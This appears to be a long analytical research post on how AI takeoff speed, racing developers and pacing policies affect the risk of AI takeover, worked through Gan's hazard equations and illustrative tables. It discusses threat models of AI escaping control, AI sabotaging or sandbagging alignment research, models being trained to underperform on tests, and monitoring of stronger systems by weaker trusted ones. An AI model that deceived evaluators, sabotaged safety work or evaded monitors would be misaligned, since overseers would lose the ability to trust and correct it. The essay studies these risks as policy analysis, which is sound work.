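In this model, faster growth is always safer if policy responds to new technology without a lag. With a lag, acceleration helps only until technology grows about 2.3-fold before the response takes effect, even though all the risk in the model is state risk. The 2.3 figure can't be read as a speed limit for AI, because A measures how much society could consume rather than how capable its AI systems are, and because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the exponents partly to make their graph clear. But some limit exists whenever better technology warrants stricter policy and that policy is delayed.

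If the planner can predict where technology will be in L years, it can order the right protection in advance, and the lag does no harm. Prediction is easier if progress is continuous. After an unexpected tenfold jump, a planner who is already spending on safety and responds at once would bring the hazard down to 63 percent of its earlier level. A planner with a lag would leave x unchanged until its response arrived, and the hazard would be ten times its earlier level in the meantime.

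Wealth may also come too late to increase spending on safety. In the model, a technology makes people richer and the world more dangerous at the same time, and people become willing to pay for safety because they are richer. In a fast takeoff, AI could become dangerous months before it had much effect on ordinary people's incomes. They would then face that danger while only as willing to pay for safety as people in a poorer society.

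Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that much depends on policy. They write that slowing technology can lower cumulative risk only if a policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite work arguing that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. A two-year policy delay would hardly count as lasting in a simulation that covers centuries, but it would span the whole of an 18-month takeoff.

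In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so their argument is also not a case against regulation.

### When developers compete

A planner who acts for everyone considers all the harm a catastrophe would do, whereas an AI company considers only its own share and may gain a great deal by finishing first. In the comments on the 2019 forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that fear of losing to a rival can make people pay for dangerous technology however rich they are.

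Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

An invented example shows why a company might join a race despite the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe in which every company loses 400, and otherwise the winner gets 100. If a company stays out and the others race anyway, it expects to lose 120. If it joins and has a one in four chance of winning, it expects to lose only 102.5. So it joins, unless its entry would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than about 4 percentage points. All the companies would be better off if nobody raced.

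Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many companies are competing. When there are few, extra resources may improve safety because companies can put more into both speed and safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely, so growing wealth can stop producing the safety that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect from it.

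Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much danger it would take to make a racing company slow down. In the model, three companies compete for a prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. If one rule bound all the companies, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered H by at least 0.0025. A company in the race accepts the month only if it lowers H by 0.083, or 33 times as much. Part of the increase, from 0.0025 to 0.0075, arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The rest, from 0.0075 to 0.083, comes from the fear of losing the prize.

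Rivals can therefore still slow down in response to danger, but only when the danger is much greater. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent risk.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which depends partly on the inputs. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into making AI more capable. If the risk is 25 percent instead, a racing company requires about 7 times the benefit that a common rule would, not 33 times.

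Companies can also offset part of the benefit of their own safety work by racing faster. Gan keeps safety's share of computing power at 5 percent in the main scenario, so the model doesn't test whether companies would choose to raise it. But when he raises every company's share to 25 percent, they respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also governed their speed. Similarly, if safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the old speed, but the companies would race faster, which would leave it at 66 percent.

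Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. Gan describes a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, since neither can be sure the other is doing so. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), competitors who get richer by racing eventually stop racing, although the result is often still worse than it could be. A team with a large enough lead may be able to take as much care as a planner would and still win.

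Companies may even deploy AI too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. Companies deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage. Deploying too early is more likely when their systems resemble one another.

In Gan's main scenario, one company slowing down on its own achieves rather little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful about commitments, because in their model rivals respond to a credible promise of more safety by slowing down too. Such a promise is hard to make credible if nobody outside the company can check how fast it is moving.

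In theory, sharing research would be more effective than restraint by one company. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Any delay in publishing would partly restore the race, and foreign competitors could also use the findings.

Companies in Gan's model also race harder when takeoff is shorter. With the strength of the contest held fixed, they put 33 percent of their computing power into capability research if takeoff would last 36 months at the standard research share, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, if it would last 12 months or less. Gan keeps the total danger at full speed the same in each case, so a shorter takeoff has more danger in each month, and a company avoids more of it by finishing early. A fast takeoff could therefore leave governments less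 time to impose a common rule just when companies are least willing to slow down without one.

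## A worked model of takeoff length and safety knowledge

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation covers centuries, so it is of little use for studying a takeoff that lasts 6 months instead of 36. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, contains a short hypothetical example on a scale of months. In it, independent risk assessors judge that AI companies working at full speed would take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to a top-expert-dominating AI, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They also judge that the government could cap the risk each company may run, which would lower the chance of takeover to about 40 percent and leave the United States ahead of China.

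The AI Futures Project puts the average hazard under the cap at roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent a month for each company over 18 months. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, the average would be closer to 0.6 percent.

The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example". It says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and it drew up the proposals in about a week. Any calculation based on these numbers shows what such judgments imply and does not measure how dangerous AI is.

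### Three equations

Gan's results on racing companies depend on a takeoff model that he fitted to this example. In the model, capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 50 percent of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

The first of Gan's equations gives F′, the pace at which capability grows:

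F′ = θ × 10^F × √(x × K)

K is the amount of computing power and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. The constant θ sets the overall speed, and Gan chooses it so that takeoff lasts 18 months. The factor 10^F represents AI's help with its own improvement, which makes research ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start for the same computing power. The square root represents diminishing returns, since a company needs four times the computing power to double its research speed. Computing power grows eightfold in 18 months, which speeds research up by a factor of 2.8. Multiplied by the factor of ten from AI's help, this makes capability grow 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

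Safety knowledge, S, means the accumulated results of safety research, measured by how much they lower the hazard rate. It grows at the pace

S′ = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)]

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. At the usual 5 percent the bracket equals 1, and knowledge grows by σ, or 0.086, a month. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company also learns from watching the systems it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the share fivefold, to 25 percent, makes the bracket 1.62, so knowledge grows only 62 percent faster.

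The third equation combines the other two:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × exp(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the pace gives a risk per month. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both risks by exp(−S). A month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of the hazard at every later level of capability, and a year removes 64 percent. S starts at zero because h and k already include the effect of whatever researchers learned before the Automated Coder.

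### Why most of the danger comes at the end

Gan assumes that each unit of capability is nine times as dangerous to gain at the end of a full-speed takeoff as at the start, even after allowing for the knowledge built up by then. The danger per unit of capability is

b × 9^F

with b equal to 0.381. State risk and step risk each make up half of it. Adding this up from F = 0 to F = 1 gives a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which is a 75 percent risk. The second half of the capability range accounts for (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or three quarters, of the total.

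The first equation determines how quickly AI crosses that second half. Solving it for capability after t months gives

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)]

By this formula, AI takes 15.1 months to reach F = ½, then covers the rest of the range, which holds three quarters of the danger, in the last 2.9 months. The table divides the takeoff into smaller intervals.

| Period | Capability at the end of it | Share of the cumulative hazard |
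|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.29 | 11 percent |
| Months 13 to 15 | 0.49 | 13 percent |
| Months 16 and 17 | 0.75 | 28 percent |
| Month 18 | 1.00 | 48 percent |

Almost half the risk comes in the final month. The first year will probably pass without a catastrophe, since the chance of one is only about 15 percent, but the world then faces a 71 percent risk over the next six months. People who took the quiet year as evidence that AI was safe would relax just as the risk rose.

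This pattern follows from assuming that danger rises ninefold and research speeds up 28-fold, neither of which Gan derived from data. The general pattern is plausible, since stronger systems are better able to escape control and AI is likely to speed up its own development. But if danger grew more evenly in the model, people would have more time to react to its first signs.

### From 75 percent to 40

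Gan gets a value for σ, the productivity of safety research, from the imagined assessors' second judgment. He treats the cap on risk as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. Capability and computing power stay constant during the pause, while safety research continues at its usual rate. Takeoff then follows the same path as it would have without the pause, but a year later.

The extra year adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 to safety knowledge, which multiplies all the later hazard by exp(−1.03), or 0.356. The cumulative hazard of 1.386 therefore falls to 0.493. The pause itself adds a little state risk. With an Automated Coder that risk starts at only 0.00235 a month and declines as knowledge grows, so the year adds 0.018. The total is

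0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511

and 1 − exp(−0.511) is 40 percent.

The match is not evidence for the model, because Gan chose σ to produce it. That value of σ may also overstate how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project expects a cap on risk to work partly through means other than extra research, for example by pushing companies to use safer but less efficient designs, spend more on monitoring, and withdraw a system they catch misbehaving. If those measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, the extra year of research accounts for less of it, and σ should be lower.

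### Changing the length of takeoff

What would the same technology do at a different speed? The next figures are illustrative calculations that apply Gan's equations to takeoffs of other lengths, and Gan did not publish them. They stretch or compress the whole capability path evenly, and keep h, k, σ and the 5 percent safety share as they were. If takeoff lasts c times as long as 18 months, the danger per unit of capability becomes

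b × 9^F × (1 + c)/2 × exp[−(c − 1) × σ × t]

where t is the month in which the 18-month takeoff reaches F. The term (1 + c)/2 appears because the state half of the danger grows with the time spent at each level, while the step half stays the same. The exponential term is the effect of having more or less safety knowledge at that level.

At the final level of capability, an 18-month takeoff has produced 1.55 units of knowledge. A 36-month takeoff has produced twice that, so a small further gain in capability is 0.32 times as dangerous (1.5 × exp(−1.55)) as in the 18-month case. A six-month takeoff has produced only a third as much knowledge as the 18-month one, and the same gain is 1.87 times as dangerous. The order is reversed at the beginning, when nobody has had time to learn anything and a slower takeoff just means longer exposure, but there is little danger at that stage.

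| Takeoff length | Cumulative hazard with no safety knowledge | Cumulative hazard with safety knowledge | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.7 | 2.30 | 90 percent |
| 18 months | 5.5 | 1.39 | 75 percent |
| 36 months | 8.2 | 0.57 | 43 percent |

The second column assumes that safety research achieves nothing from the Automated Coder onwards. In that case a longer takeoff is more dangerous, as state risk alone would suggest. With learning, the longer takeoff is safer, because a 36-month takeoff has only 50% more exposure than an 18-month one but reaches each level of capability with twice the knowledge.

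Forecasters consider all three lengths possible. According to Gan, the median length of this stretch in the AI Futures Model's published forecasts ranges from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentile ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### When effort rises during takeoff

So far, safety effort has been fixed at a 5 percent share. In the next case, people become alarmed and companies raise the share to 25 percent six months after takeoff begins. They divert the extra computing power from customer use, so capability research doesn't slow. These figures are also illustrative.

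| Takeoff length | Risk if the safety share stays at 5 percent | Risk if it rises to 25 percent after six months | Value of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90 percent | 90 percent | Nothing |
| 18 months | 75 percent | 57 percent | 18 points |
| 36 months | 43 percent | 17 percent | 26 points |

In the six-month takeoff, the response begins on the day takeoff ends, too late to reduce the hazard. It removes 39 percent of the cumulative hazard in the 18-month takeoff and 66 percent in the 36-month one. Risk is 73 percentage points lower in a 36-month takeoff with the response than in a six-month takeoff. The extra time for ordinary safety research accounts for 47 of those points, and the response for the other 26. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff can therefore give a fairly low estimate of risk without being very optimistic about how people will react.

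A slower response reduces the risk less. If companies raise the share after 12 months instead of six, the risk rises by 10 percentage points to 67 percent in the 18-month takeoff, and by 5 percentage points to 22 percent in the 36-month one.

It may be unrealistic to assume that people act after six months however long takeoff lasts. By then the hazard rate has reached about 1 percent a month in the 18-month takeoff, but only 0.4 percent in the 36-month one. If people act only when the rate reaches 1 percent, they wait until about month 25 of the longer takeoff. The response then lowers the risk from 43 percent to 34 percent, a reduction of 9 points instead of 26. So a slow takeoff increases the value of the response only if people use the extra time to act on test results and small failures while the danger is still low.

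In a short takeoff, safety work reduces risk more if it is done before anyone is alarmed. If the safety share were 25 percent from the first day, the risk in a six-month takeoff would be 82 percent instead of 90. If researchers had done an extra year of safety research before takeoff began, at the usual rate and with results that carried over, the risk would be 56 percent.

Early research is more valuable in this model because it protects every system that comes later. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a company should concentrate its extra safety work early in takeoff, relative to the computing power it gives to customers. Such a plan lowers the risk from 75 percent to 51 percent without delaying any gain in capability, if customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff. Endogenous effort tends to come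 later, once the danger is obvious, when there may be little of the takeoff left for new knowledge to protect.

### An instant jump

If AI went instantly from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, nobody would spend time with the systems in between. There would be no state risk, but nobody would learn anything either, so S would still be zero. In this illustrative calculation, step risk alone gives a cumulative hazard of 2.75, or a 94 percent risk.

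As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, society skips the dangerous years in between, but here the protection those years would have produced is worth more. The result also depends on treating the jump's step risk as the sum of the risks of many small steps. A large jump could be more dangerous than that if developers understood the final system less well than they would have understood each small improvement, or less dangerous if each small step would have given AI a separate chance to escape.

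In this case the takeoff is instantaneous, so no response during it can help. An extra year of ordinary safety research beforehand would lower the risk from 94 percent to 62 percent, provided the results worked on a system far stronger than any the researchers had seen.

### Starting from a lower risk

Many people would reject the 75 percent. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes it as the upper end of a range and also uses 25 percent. He notes elsewhere that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that AI researchers' median answers in surveys are between 5 and 10 percent.

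When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, Gan assumes that the cap on risk lowers it to 10 percent, which removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard as before. The productivity of safety research is then unchanged, and every hazard in the model shrinks by the same factor. The illustrative calculations therefore give the same ratios at any starting level of risk. Compared with an 18-month takeoff, a six-month takeoff has 1.66 times the cumulative hazard, a 36-month takeoff has 0.41 times, and a jump has 1.98 times.

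| 18 months | 6 months | 36 months | 18 months with the response | 36 months with the response | Instant jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 90 | 43 | 57 | 17 | 94 |
| 25 percent | 38 | 11 | 16 | 4 | 43 |
| 10 percent | 16 | 4 | 6 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 5 percent | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 10 |

If an 18-month takeoff carries a 10 percent risk, these assumptions imply a 19 percent risk for a jump, far below Rohin Shah's 70 percent. Shah's 10 percent estimate already assumed a gradual takeoff and people who respond to problems, so a closer comparison sets the risk of a 36-month takeoff with the response at 10 percent. The model then gives 37 percent for an 18-month takeoff with the response, 72 percent for a six-month takeoff and 78 percent for a jump.

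The last figure is so close to Shah's partly by luck, because Gan's parameters have nothing to do with Shah's reasoning. Even so, a person can consistently believe that AI is 90 percent likely to turn out well in a slow takeoff and would probably end in catastrophe in a fast one. The loss of time to learn could account for most of the difference, even if alignment is no harder in a fast takeoff. The 72 percent for a smooth six-month takeoff is more troubling for an optimist, since it is nearly as high as the figure for a jump.

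Gan did not calculate how the risk changes with takeoff length, but he reran his results with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. Those results show how productive safety research must be for a regulator to promise both a limit on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year. In the main scenario, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, and a policy of learning first can keep them if the research is at least 69 percent as productive. Both percentages stay the same at every level of risk because Gan lowers the hazard limit along with the risk, from 4.9 percent a month to 1.0, 0.37 and 0.18 percent.

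### Gan's own 36-month version

Gan also models a 36-month takeoff, but to answer a different question. He keeps the risk at 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent after a year's pause, and he keeps the same growth and allocation of computing power and the same tenfold speed-up from AI's help with research. He then refits the pace of research, the scale of the hazard and the productivity of safety research to match.

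The risk stays at 75 percent over a takeoff twice as long only if the systems themselves are more dangerous. Before any protection, the state risk of the final system has to be 9.1 a month instead of 2.8. This version therefore describes a slow takeoff with a more dangerous technology, whereas the 43 percent above is for the same technology at a slower pace. Gan's appendix assumes that the risk stays at 75 percent, so it isn't evidence that takeoff length makes no difference.

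He wants to see whether his conclusions about policy still hold. All but one of the comparisons keep the same direction. Safety research is almost exactly as productive as before, removing about 8 percent of later hazard a month. The minimum productivity needed to keep both promises falls from 57 to 50 percent of the fitted value. A policy of learning for a year and then putting all spare computing power into safety leaves a risk of 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent. But under this policy customers lose 43 percent of the value of their services over five years instead of 13 percent, because they get nothing until takeoff ends.

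The exception is the limit on monthly hazard when safety research is half as productive as Gan's fitted value. With an 18-month takeoff, enforcing the limit raises total risk by 6.6 points, because companies must spend so long at dangerous capability levels while they learn. With a 36-month takeoff, it lowers total risk by 0.3 points.

### What the results depend on

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan calls this the central unknown in his model, and the effect of takeoff length depends heavily on it. The table shows further illustrative calculations, which all keep the risk of an 18-month takeoff at 75 percent and leave out the response.

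| Safety research | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's fitted productivity | 90 percent | 75 percent | 43 percent |
| Same productivity, but knowledge loses half its value over the takeoff | 83 percent | 75 percent | 55 percent |
| Half as productive | 77 percent | 75 percent | 66 percent |
| No effect | 60 percent | 75 percent | 88 percent |

If safety research is half as productive as Gan supposes, shortening takeoff from 18 months to six hardly changes the risk. If the research has no effect, a fast takeoff is safer, because people spend less time with systems they don't know how to control. So anyone who argues that a slow takeoff is safer because people will learn must also believe that what they learn will make AI safer.

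The last row also applies in a more hopeful case, where AI speeds up safety research exactly as much as capability research. Researchers would then know just as much about safety at each level of capability however fast takeoff was, and a longer takeoff would only add state risk. Gan's main scenario instead assumes that a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge whether the AI available to help is an Automated Coder or better than every human expert. If AI speeds up both kinds of research about equally, as Shah expects, most of the effect in the first row would disappear, at least for research that AI can do without waiting for people.

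Another weak point is the main scenario's assumption that everything researchers learn from early systems protects just as well against the strongest ones. The second row assumes that this protection declines smoothly instead, and slow takeoffs still have a large advantage. But if the loss were sudden, so that no safety method worked on systems past the halfway point, the risk would be above 95 percent at all three takeoff lengths under Gan's original hazard functions. This is close to Shah's worry about methods that people can test only on systems too weak to take over.

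The model also stops counting danger when AI reaches the top-expert level. The reason Gan suggests is that an AI of that ability, if people still control it, could help align its successors. But the hazard rate peaks at that point, at 1.2 a month in the 18-month takeoff, and half of it is state risk, which doesn't disappear just because capability has stopped growing. If the state risk continued and declined only as fast as ordinary safety research reduced it, catastrophe would be almost certain after an 18-month takeoff, and the total risk after a 36-month takeoff would be 87 percent instead of 43 percent.

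Gan does try two versions in which danger continues after takeoff, but he rescales the hazard so that the total at full speed is still 75 percent. These versions are useful for comparing his policies, but not for estimating how dangerous the period after takeoff would be. That period could matter as much as the takeoff itself to a forecaster who relies on endogenous effort, because a response that came too late for a six-month takeoff might still help in the months that followed, if people had survived and were still in control.

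## Ways effort could keep up with a fast takeoff

In the worked model, a response that began six months into a six-month takeoff came too late to reduce the risk. Effort might still keep up if it did not have to wait for people to become alarmed and organise it. AI systems might do the safety research. People might act on forecasts before any warning, or agree on rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a certain level of capability. They might also slow the takeoff, so its speed would depend partly on their effort.

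### Safety research done by AI

Human researchers take years to train, but a company with an AI system that can do research can run thousands of copies of it. If these copies worked on safety, safety effort would grow with AI's abilities as well as with people's alarm, and a faster takeoff would make it grow faster.

AI can already do some of this work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes a project in which models from the AI company Anthropic and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety. Both sides had five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. However, the project had a measurable result, and IFP notes that AI's gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. One messier problem is determining whether an AI's good behaviour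 is sincere, which nobody can measure reliably.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the probability of an AI disaster isn't fixed and depends on people's choices, including how carefully developers train a model and how well they can see what it is doing. He adds that the same AI systems could help if people direct them well. But he doesn't expect better safety research to be enough. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had written that capabilities must also improve more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

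Adding AI researchers may speed up a safety project less than the increase in research-years suggests, because experiments and human review still take calendar time. Suppose a project needs 200 research-years of thinking, five rounds of experiments that take a month each, and two months for people to check the results and decide what to do. A hundred human researchers finish the thinking in two years, so the project takes 31 months. Ten thousand AI researchers of the same ability finish the thinking in about a week, but the project still takes more than seven months. The workforce is a hundred times larger, but the project is only about four times as fast and ends too late for a six-month takeoff. Adding even more AI researchers would hardly help, but if the existing ones designed better experiments and needed only three rounds, the project would take just over five months.

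In the worked model, the risk in a six-month takeoff is 90 percent if AI does not speed up safety research, and 60 percent if AI speeds it up as much as capability research. In a further illustrative calculation with Gan's equations, the risk is 77 percent if only half of safety knowledge comes from work that AI speeds up that much and the other half takes calendar time.

The AI Futures Project thinks time gained late in takeoff is worth more than time gained early, partly because smarter AI can then help with alignment and governance. Early safety work looks better in Gan's model because the model leaves out this help. The AI Futures Project's view seems right if people can trust what the AI produces.

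Using AI to do the safety research may not work, because an AI with goals of its own might do alignment research badly on purpose, or align the next system with itself instead of with people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a Google DeepMind safety researcher who says that people can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

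Developers can have separately trained AI systems check one another's work, and use weaker systems that they already trust to monitor stronger ones. These checks work best when the stronger system is only slightly ahead. In a fast takeoff, developers might have to find a new trusted checker every few weeks, and they would need a reason to trust each one.

### Acting on forecasts

If protection is ready before the first warning, the response lag no longer matters. In the worked model, an extra year of ordinary safety research before a six-month takeoff lowered the risk from 90 percent to 56 percent, a larger reduction than any response during the takeoff could achieve.

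People sometimes act on forecasts. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too quickly for people to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

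Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both of their companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with about 3 percent of OpenAI's and about 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. IFP later put the total number of signatories above 1,300.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies, so it was not based on foresight alone. Amodei's call in September for slower progress was also partly a reaction to what he had seen, because he thought AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer. A rapid but continuous takeoff provides that kind of evidence of fast progress even if no AI has yet done serious harm.

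Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understated the danger. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was. But the ambiguity also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for anything that requires sacrifice.

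Politicians may be harder to persuade than AI researchers. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei worried that early policy actions were at least a year behind AI's progress, a lag at least twice as long as a six-month takeoff. A reader of one of the AI Futures Project's plans objected that it seemed to assume political leaders would accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence was under way, an idea that would sound absurd to most presidential candidates.

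IFP tries to get round this by recommending measures that would be worth taking even if the forecasts were wrong. For example, it wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and agencies to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Such measures are easier to agree on than a slowdown, but they do less to solve the alignment problem.

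### Rules that take effect automatically

In the earlier example with five doublings between the warning and the danger, a 12-month response was seven months too late if capability doubled every month. Suppose those 12 months consist of two to notice the problem, six to decide, three to develop a remedy and one to deploy it. If people make the decision and develop the remedy before the warning, the response takes three months and is ready two months before the danger, even though capability still doubles every month.

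A pause is the easiest remedy to prepare because it doesn't depend on what the fault turns out to be. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers would pause when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought AGI companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The difficult part is deciding what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, since two experts could agree with the statement but set thresholds that would be reached years apart.

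Under the plan in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), either technical staff or leaders could start an emergency pause. The project would also have to make a positive case for safety at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage. Development normally continues until someone shows that it is dangerous, but at a checkpoint it would not continue until someone showed that it was safe, so a slow decision would delay AI rather than protection.

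IFP proposes a gentler rule of the same kind. The government would identify the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them in advance. If companies exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. People who doubt that automated research will become that dangerous can accept the rule, because they don't expect it to take effect. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today.

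Someone still has to establish that AI has reached the threshold. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees an Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. Companies might also train their AI to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and using AI to review the company's research. It wants governments and companies to try out the rules now, so that working versions are ready for immediate use.

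### Slowing the takeoff itself

Pacing is a response that lengthens the takeoff, whereas the responses discussed so far have to fit within a takeoff of a given length. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways the US government could pace the takeoff.

| Option | What companies would have to do | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
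| Minimum shares of computing power | Use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research | Most of the time gained comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Older models for AI research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to judge what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Keep below a maximum risk, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors | Companies will press the assessors to call their AI safe |

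The group would start with the pause because it needs the least preparation. It would then choose between minimum shares and older models, and work towards a limit on risk. It considers that limit the best option if governments can carry it out competently.

Companies would have to publish their required safety research because regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used the computing power meant for safety research to make its AI more capable would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. Publication may make the research less useful, though, since a company won't want to experiment with its best methods if it then has to reveal them.

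Even a strict limit on risk would allow a lot of danger. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A limit of 1 percent a month would allow about 14,000 times that risk per hour, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

The nine-month rule has the largest effect when takeoff is fast. If capability doubles every seven months, the newest model is about 2.4 times as capable as one from nine months before, so researchers lose only a little by using the older one. If capability doubled every month, the newest model would be about 500 times as capable. The rule would prevent a gap that wide, because new models could not help build their successors for nine months. A company could not go through thirty versions in six months with each one improving the next.

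People who expect slow progress may accept the rule because they think they would give up little by following it. The public would also get to use each model before it did any AI research, and would have time to discover its faults. Under the rule, AI would take longer to become capable enough to sabotage research or align its successor with itself.

Amodei also proposes legislation in his November essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles from Amodei's essay, including evaluators who work inside the companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

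Some critics object to who would be in charge of pacing AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A rule that froze every company in its current position would benefit the leader, whatever its motives.

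The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026, also called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Meanwhile, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited facilities, and AI research is open to view. Huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment during the pause, which can be extended if they don't solve it.

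Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's authors give only a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it will happen, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. On his estimate, ten extra years and the cooperation of both governments would still leave more risk than Rohin Shah's original 10 percent.

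Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because a deal is more likely once the United States has a good version of the rules in place.

### How long rivals can hold back

The letter's signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A government can relieve that pressure for the companies it regulates, but not for foreign ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would catch up in about a year.

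Gan builds this estimate into a model with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first about 80 percent of its progress comes from adopting the leader's methods, and it has less to adopt as the gap closes.

Slowing down unilaterally can backfire in this model. If both countries race, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the global risk to 97 percent, and a rule requiring older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end of takeoff, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Limiting capability research to a fixed 5 percent of computing power and giving safety a fixed 25 percent lowers the global risk to 41 percent. So the rules that gain time late in takeoff, when the AI Futures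 Project most wants it, may be the worst ones to adopt without China.

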